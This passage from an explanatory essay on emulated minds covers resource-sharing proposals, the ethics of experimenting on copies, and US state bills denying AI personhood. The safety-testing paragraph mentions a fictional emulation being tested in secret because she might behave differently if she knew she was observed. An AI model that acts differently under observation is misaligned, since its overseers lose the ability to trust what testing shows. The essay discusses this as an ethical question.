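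At today's prices, the argument supports giving resources to humans, because the \$350 million needed to run one emulation for a year could instead give 35,000 people \$10,000 each. If emulations became far cheaper, Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which humans keep a tiny share of resources, such as 0.01 percent. They think digital minds could create so much wealth that even this share would give humans most of what they wanted.

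### Research on copies

Some of the most valuable experiments on copies would be the hardest to justify. Karnofsky's rules would let a woman's copy meditate for years on her behalf, as long as the copy knew it was a copy and could stop. But they would forbid an experiment that worked only if the copy believed it was the original.

Safety testing has the same difficulty. The company in Bradley and Saad's story secretly places Emma in virtual situations to see how she behaves, because she might act differently if she knew it was a test. Bradley and Saad count systematic deception among the wrongs developers could easily commit while making an emulation safe. As a compromise, people could agree before their scan that their copies might face hidden tests. The copies would remember agreeing, but they couldn't withdraw from a test they didn't know about.

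### What current law says

No legislature appears to have written a law for emulated people, but several American states have passed or considered AI laws that could cover them by accident. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that declare AI non-conscious, deny it legal personhood or do something similar. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved another by 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

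These bills mostly respond to present-day AI. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that one aim of a planned Kentucky bill is to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. But the wording of such bills can be much broader. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI to include software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which would seem to describe an emulation. *Ohio House Bill 469* quotes the bill as declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law.

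A Missouri Senate bill would bar AI systems from marrying, managing companies or owning property (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). A Missouri House bill defines an AI system's owner as anyone who creates, controls or operates it. If courts applied such laws to emulations, Ana would be legally dead, her heirs would inherit her house, and the company running her two copies would own them.

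The Regulatory Review objects that laws of this kind permanently close the question of AI personhood. A later legislature could repeal them, but the copies would have no vote or standing to sue in the meantime.
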